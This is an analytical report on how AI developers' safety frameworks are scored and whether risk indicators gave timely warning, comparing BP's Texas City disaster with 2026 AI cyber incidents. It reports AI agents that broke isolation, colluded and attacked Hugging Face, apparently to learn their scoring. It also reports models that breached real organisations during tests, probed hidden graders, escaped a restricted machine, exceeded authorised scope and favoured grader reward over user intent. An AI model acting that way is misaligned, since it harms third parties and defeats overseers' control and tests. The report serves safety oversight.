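Another limit is the treatment of models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

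### Scoring a developer's whole programme

Since a company's promises vary so much in strength, several groups have tried to score them. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under their standard, companies should pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches a stated level, the control indicator must reach its own stated level, and if it can't, the company should pause. In the example above, such a rule might require filters that resist a skilled attacker for 40 hours once a model completes 12 steps of the network attack.

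No company came close to the full standard. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion, was 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
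| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The ceiling is lowest for analysis and evaluation, which covers indicators and thresholds. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Governance has the highest ceiling, perhaps because companies can borrow audit and oversight practices from other industries, while methods for measuring AI risk are still immature. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

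These scores have the same weakness as any other weighted average. Suppose a framework earns 90% for defining its containment measures, which prevent theft or escape of the model, and 50% for proof that they suffice. With weights of 60 and 40, the result is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

A reader might take 74% as a sign that containment is in fairly good order, even though the evidence for it is only half complete. With no proof at all, the framework would still get 54%. If measures counted only to the extent that the company had shown they work, the score would be 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and with no proof it would be zero. That is closer to how a decision-maker should treat untested containment measures.

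The same thing can happen across the four parts. Their ceilings average just under 54%, which suggests that the parts carry equal weight in the total. If so, a framework could score zero on analysis and evaluation, leaving even excellent committees with no way to know when to act, and still get 44% by matching the ceiling on the other three. That is ten points more than Anthropic's actual score.

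The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader. It covers 37 indicators in six areas, and only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. Seven experts reviewed the evidence on each company and graded every area, using their own weights. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic received a C+ and the other two received a C, though OpenAI was only 0.02 short of a C+.

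Anthropic came first in both ratings, but 34% and a C+ give very different impressions of how far it has to go. The 34% rates a document against the practice of mature industries, while the C+ is a panel's opinion of the company's wider conduct. Neither score means much without its component scores. In the Future of Life Institute's index, for instance, Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety. The D+ concerns its readiness for the most extreme risks, which openness about other matters doesn't reduce.

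Missing evidence affects the index as well. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method doesn't suit companies that let users download their models. That objection is fair for any indicator that depends on monitoring customers. It is less convincing against the reviewers' main request, that Mistral publish a full safety framework, because a company can do that however it distributes its models.

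### From published policy to practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, with little regard for its quality, and that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) reported the gap between commitments and practice as its main finding. By July, the institute's reviewers considered the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI an unreliable guide to their practice.

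Ratings can also be slow to reflect an important change. If 65 criteria were weighted equally, a pledge to pause would account for about 1.5 percentage points of the score. Anthropic still led the July index after removing its pledge, even though the reviewers criticised the removal and asked the company to reverse it.

To find out whether a rating predicts practice, someone would have to record each threshold crossing and check whether the company did what its policy required on time. Nine companies are too few for a precise answer, since the correlation between their ranking by score and their ranking by conduct would have to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Conduct is also hard to rank. OpenAI has publicly paused training and cancelled a release, which could mean that its controls work better than its rivals' do, that its models misbehave more, or that it discloses more.

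Until such a record exists, a low score for a published policy is more informative than a high one. If a company has no written threshold and has named nobody who can halt a release, employees and regulators have nothing to hold it to after a bad result. A company with a high score has at least given them specific commitments to check.

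## Whether the indicators have given warning in time

A developer can keep every commitment in its policy and still act too late because its indicators moved too late. An indicator can also move in time without anyone acting on it. Telling these failures apart requires asking the same questions about every case: what people were tracking, when it moved, what they decided, what happened, and how much time they had. The best-documented case comes from an oil refinery, because investigators could read the company's files and interview its staff.

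### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a processing unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) shows what BP's managers had been watching.

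The refinery's managers mostly watched the injury rate, which is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time employees per year. In July 2004 they told BP's head of refining that the rate was their "best ever". BP's rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury and ignored leaks that hurt nobody. Leaks and other escapes of material, which BP counted separately, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The injury rate measured personal safety (falls, cuts, vehicle accidents), while the leaks concerned process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases.

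There were many other signs that process safety was getting worse.

| Date | Warning | Time before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | The site's process safety manager shows that Texas City accounts for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year | 7 months |
| End of 2004 | The site has completed only 33% of the actions that its own incident investigations called for | 12 weeks |
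| January 2005 | Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees report "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | 9 weeks |
| 20 February 2005 | The site's safety manager writes that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening" | 31 days |
| 15 March 2005 | The site's safety plan warns that the refinery will probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months | 8 days |

Managers responded mainly by telling workers to follow the rules. BP's refining executives asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the head of the refinery got less than half of the cut restored. A senior BP safety executive told the CSB that the leadership had considered stepping in further but didn't, because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

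BP later commissioned an outside panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. BP also had some of the right measures, but apparently "did not understand or accept" what they indicated about the risk of a major accident.

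The most specific warning was that the liquid in that tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three quarters of startups in the five years before the explosion. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't check the computer records. On the day of the explosion, the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the real level was 158 feet.

Incentives mattered as well. The share of process safety actions that the site completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager blamed BP's decision in 2003 to drop this measure from its bonus formula. The section before last described how rewarding people for a measure can make it unreliable, but at Texas City people neglected the measure after the reward was removed.

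These warnings came in time to act on. For at least seven months, several measures of process safety were bad or getting worse, which gave managers enough time to inspect the equipment, replace broken instruments and move the office trailers where the victims were working. But BP's executives trusted a different number. The warnings are still easy to overrate in hindsight. The site had many hundreds of leaks a year without a disaster on this scale, so the rising count couldn't show when one would happen. The forecast of a death is also less remarkable than it looks, because accidents at the refinery had killed 23 people in the previous 30 years. If those deaths had occurred separately and at random, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would have been 68%. The real figure is lower because some of them happened together.

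Afterwards the CSB asked BP's board to make sure that senior executives used both leading and lagging indicators of process safety, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*.

### Do engineering indicators predict outcomes?

One accident can make an indicator look better or worse than it is, so the proper test would compare many projects. There is little evidence of this kind. *Investigation of Leading Indicators for Systems Engineering Effectiveness in Model-Centric Programs* (Rhodes, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Orlowski in which 59% of the higher-performing programmes made heavier use of leading indicators.

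That number means little without the matching figure for the lower-performing programmes. Heavy use would be associated with success if that figure was 30%, but hardly at all if it was 55%. Even a large difference wouldn't show that the indicators had predicted anything, since a well-run programme probably does more of everything, including measurement. Rhodes also cites work by Elm and Goldenson that links effective systems engineering to better project results, but this work covers the whole discipline and provides little evidence on whether any one indicator warns correctly.

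The way engineers have chosen indicators doesn't show whether those indicators give warning in time. NDIA and PSM's *System Development Performance Measurement* (2011), from a US defence trade association and a measurement programme, recommends nine indicators. A workshop of 35 experts and a smaller core team chose them from more than 40 candidates. Predictive insight was one of their criteria, and they set aside some candidates that lacked it, but they judged this by discussion without checking it against finished projects. Another criterion was that an indicator should already be in common use, which favours familiar measures over better ones.

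The Navy's study of aircraft weight, described in the first section, therefore remains the strongest test here, and it supported only a choice between green, yellow and red. Engineers have not proved that leading indicators work, so the better argument for AI developers to adopt them is that waiting for the outcome is worse.

### Cyber capability in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend implied, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

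If a hospital's security team had decided in November 2025 to be ready for models that could handle tasks four times as long as models could then handle, two doublings at 8 months each would have given it 16 months. The February estimate of the doubling time cut that to 9.4 months. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend on Epoch's cyber index, and if the same lead applied here, the team would have had 2.4 months. The 90% interval for that lead is 3 to 13 months, so the team could have had anywhere from 6.4 months to no time left.

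This indicator predicted the direction of change correctly but underestimated its pace. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but a trend that passes such checks on past data can still fail to predict the next model.

AISI can't say how far the new models exceeded the trend, because its test had too few tasks that were hard enough for them. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

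A second indicator, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network described in earlier sections, gave a different kind of warning. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days later, averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

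A straight line through the first two averages would have predicted about 20 steps for a model announced when Mythos Preview was. That is very close to its actual average, though with only two points this may be luck. But the same line doesn't reach all 32 steps until late September, almost six months after a model had finished the attack. An attacker needs only one successful run, and the best runs reach the end long before the average does. To get warning of a completed attack, a developer should track the furthest step that any attempt reaches, or the share of attempts that pass each stage.

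The result also went out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other test network, which simulates industrial equipment. By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished that network in 3 of 10 attempts and the first one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, 3 and 6 could differ by chance, but finishing a network that no earlier model had finished is stronger evidence of improvement. The improvement came from a later version of a model that AISI had already tested, so testing each model only once would have missed it. Neither network had active defenders, and AISI would not conclude from them that the model could break into a well-defended company.

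Anthropic acted on its own tests before release. Staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, and on 7 April the company announced that it would give access only to selected partners, who could use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic states that its scaling policy did not require this decision. The tests gave six weeks' warning of the danger, but the policy had no cyber threshold, so people had to use their judgement about how to respond.

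Some evidence suggests that delaying general access helped. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious software flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Finding a flaw lets the software's owner repair it before an attacker uses it. However, spending on searching for flaws also rose sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

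OpenAI's two cyber risk levels, High and Critical, show how much warning an official classification can give. The company first treated a model as High, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September and began giving selected customers access two days later.

If High is treated as the alert threshold for Critical, it gave almost seven months' warning. That is slightly more than the six months the imaginary developer in the thresholds section needed to build safeguards, but less than the nine months it needed once the gap between tests was included. It isn't clear that OpenAI made full use of the time. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused internal work on Astra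 that did not meet its strengthened controls, so some of that work had evidently gone ahead before the controls were in place. The more specific warning, that Critical could not be ruled out, came only 27 days before the first customers got access.

### Break-ins during tests

The two most serious known incidents of the summer happened before anyone had declared a model Critical. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably done it, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

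METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main goal was to understand how the test would score them.

Published indicators had pointed to parts of the attack. OpenAI had rated its models High for cyber ability since February, and AISI had shown in April that a model could take over a simulated network from beginning to end. As for the models' tendency to misbehave, METR had already caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to uncover the hidden tests used to grade it, which is close to the motive METR later described in the attack. But METR had not predicted the intrusion. The cheating it reported took place inside a test, and no one had published an estimate of the chance that agents would leave a test and attack a real company. Tests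 of one agent at a time also couldn't have shown what hundreds would do together.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one used only internally) had breached three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

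Also in April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the rating to low only after the breaches, which made the rating a lagging indicator. A rating that doesn't change until after models have broken into other people's systems can't help anyone decide how carefully to test them. The original rating can still be defended, since it concerned catastrophic harm and the breaches were not a catastrophe.

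The text around the two-word rating gave a better idea of what might go wrong, but the reassuring rating was easier to find, as the reassuring figure had been at Texas City. The same document warned that Anthropic's methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems, and it described the test, mentioned earlier, in which the model escaped from a restricted computer.

None of these published indicators measured the containment of the tests, which failed at both companies. Developers reported what their models could do and were inclined to do, and apparently assumed that the test environment was closed. If a developer runs 2,000 test environments and configures 99.5% of them correctly, a model could still reach the outside world from the other ten. The share of environments that an independent check has confirmed as closed would be a key control indicator, and cheaper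 to measure than most in this field.

### When the warning has to arrive

A warning due just before release would have come too late for all of these break-ins. Mythos 5 and the internal model carried out theirs while Anthropic was still testing or using them under its own control, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The frameworks in the last section are weakest during this period, because several of their firmest commitments begin only at release.

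Before Anthropic let staff use Mythos Preview widely, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review before internal use. The model passed, but early versions then caused most of the few dozen significant incidents that Anthropic later counted in internal use. Anthropic acknowledges that it found problems in its safety processes only after it had started using the model. Checking a model before internal use is clearly the right idea, but 24 hours is too short to find rare behaviour.

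The harm happened during the cyber test that would have revealed the danger, so the test's result could not have served as a warning. Engineers deal with this problem by testing in stages. An aircraft taxis before it flies, and it flies over empty land before it carries passengers. An AI developer could first test each new model in an environment with no outside connection, with a few agents and close monitoring, and add agents or connections only after reviewing how the model behaved. The developer would have to base the level of containment for the first stage on the trend across earlier models, since the new model would have no results yet. That trend would have justified strict containment well before July.

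### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026). In the tests, the model did not reliably stay within what people had authorised it to do.

This is the clearest example in 2026 of a test of a model's tendencies stopping a launch. The warning came at most a few weeks before the planned date, which was enough because cancelling a release takes much less time than building a safeguard. The warning could not protect OpenAI's own staff and systems, because the company had to run the model to find out how it behaved.

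The July intrusion probably helped, because OpenAI's agents had gone far outside their authorised scope only two months earlier and the company had a strong reason to test for that. Incidents are lagging indicators of one model's safety, but they can show which leading indicator to watch in the next model. The cancellation doesn't show that OpenAI solved the underlying problem. An earlier section described a complaint about a related fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, which is said to pursue what a grader will value over what the user wants.

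### The time each warning gave

The table compares the cases. The times are approximate, and each runs from when the measure had clearly changed until the harm or the release.

| Case | What moved | Decision | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Leaks and other process safety measures | More emphasis on following rules | 15 deaths | 7 months or more |
| AISI's cyber trend | Doubling time, from 8 to 4.7 months | Work on harder tests and advice to businesses | Two models exceeded the new trend | About 2 months |
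| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's cyber tests | Access for selected partners only | No general release | Up to 6 weeks |
| Astra, first alert | High level for an earlier model | Safeguards for High | Critical level reached | 7 months |
| Astra, second alert | Critical "cannot be ruled out" | Stronger controls, limited access | Release to selected customers | 27 days |
| Hugging Face | High cyber level, then METR's finding on cheating | Testing continued | Intrusion at another company | 5 months for ability, under 6 weeks for tendency |
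| Anthropic's breaches | Alignment risk "higher than for previous models" | Testing continued | Breaches of three organisations | Less than a month, or none |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of staying within scope | Release cancelled | No release | A few weeks at most |

The warnings with the longest lead time came from slow, general measures, and in the two cases that ended in harm, people did not act on them strongly enough. The warnings that changed a decision were specific, came late, and reached people who could still say no to a launch. This makes sense because a change in a measure seven months ahead can have other explanations, while a model that ignores its instructions a few weeks before launch is hard to explain away. More lead time therefore won't help much unless people have agreed beforehand what they must do about an early, ambiguous signal.

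### Learning from so few cases

Eight rows are weak evidence for that pattern. Seven concern AI in 2026 and involve only two developers, whose staff read the same news and whose models have similar skills. Even if an indicator had moved before each of three independent incidents, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, because an indicator with that rate would detect all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

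Case studies also start from the harm and look back for warnings, and almost any disaster has some warning before it. Suppose an industry releases 100 models and an alarm goes off for 42 of them.

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 38 |
| No alarm | 1 | 57 |

An investigator who studied the five harms would find that four had a warning and would criticise the managers who ignored it. But a manager facing an alarm would have known only that about one alarm in ten comes before serious harm. Both are right, and judging the indicator fairly requires all four numbers. Nobody writes up the right-hand column, and it has not been published for AI in 2026.

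Successful warnings distort the record further. If the developers in this example had acted on all 42 alarms and prevented all four harms, the record would show 42 alarms with no harm after any of them, and one harm with no alarm. The indicator would look worse than useless because its warnings had worked. GPT-6.1 Astra's absence from the market doesn't show whether the warning about it prevented harm or was a false alarm that deprived OpenAI of a good product.

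Comparing similar models can help a little. GPT-5.5 had roughly the same cyber ability as the early version of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI launched it. As Epoch AI notes, sceptics point out that no cyber catastrophe followed. That is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that Anthropic was overcautious about Mythos Preview. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at building working attacks, and the older tests on which the two models looked equal were nearly saturated.

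A developer can also keep studying a model it has decided not to release. If OpenAI ran GPT-6.1 Astra on realistic tasks in a closed environment, it could count how often the model exceeded its authority and estimate how much damage those actions would have done. Near misses are another source of evidence, since they are much more common than disasters. At Texas City, the liquid in the tower had repeatedly risen above the gauge's range during earlier startups, and a developer's monitoring records may hold similar events that nobody has reviewed.

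Above all, someone has to record each alarm when it happens, with a forecast and a date, before anyone knows the outcome. Companies may not want to share such records. The experts who met for NDIA and PSM had the same problem in 2011, when they wanted data from past projects to compare with new ones but the companies' databases were confidential. One suggestion was for the government to build its own database for the whole industry. The experts agreed that the idea deserved more work but did not decide who should do it.
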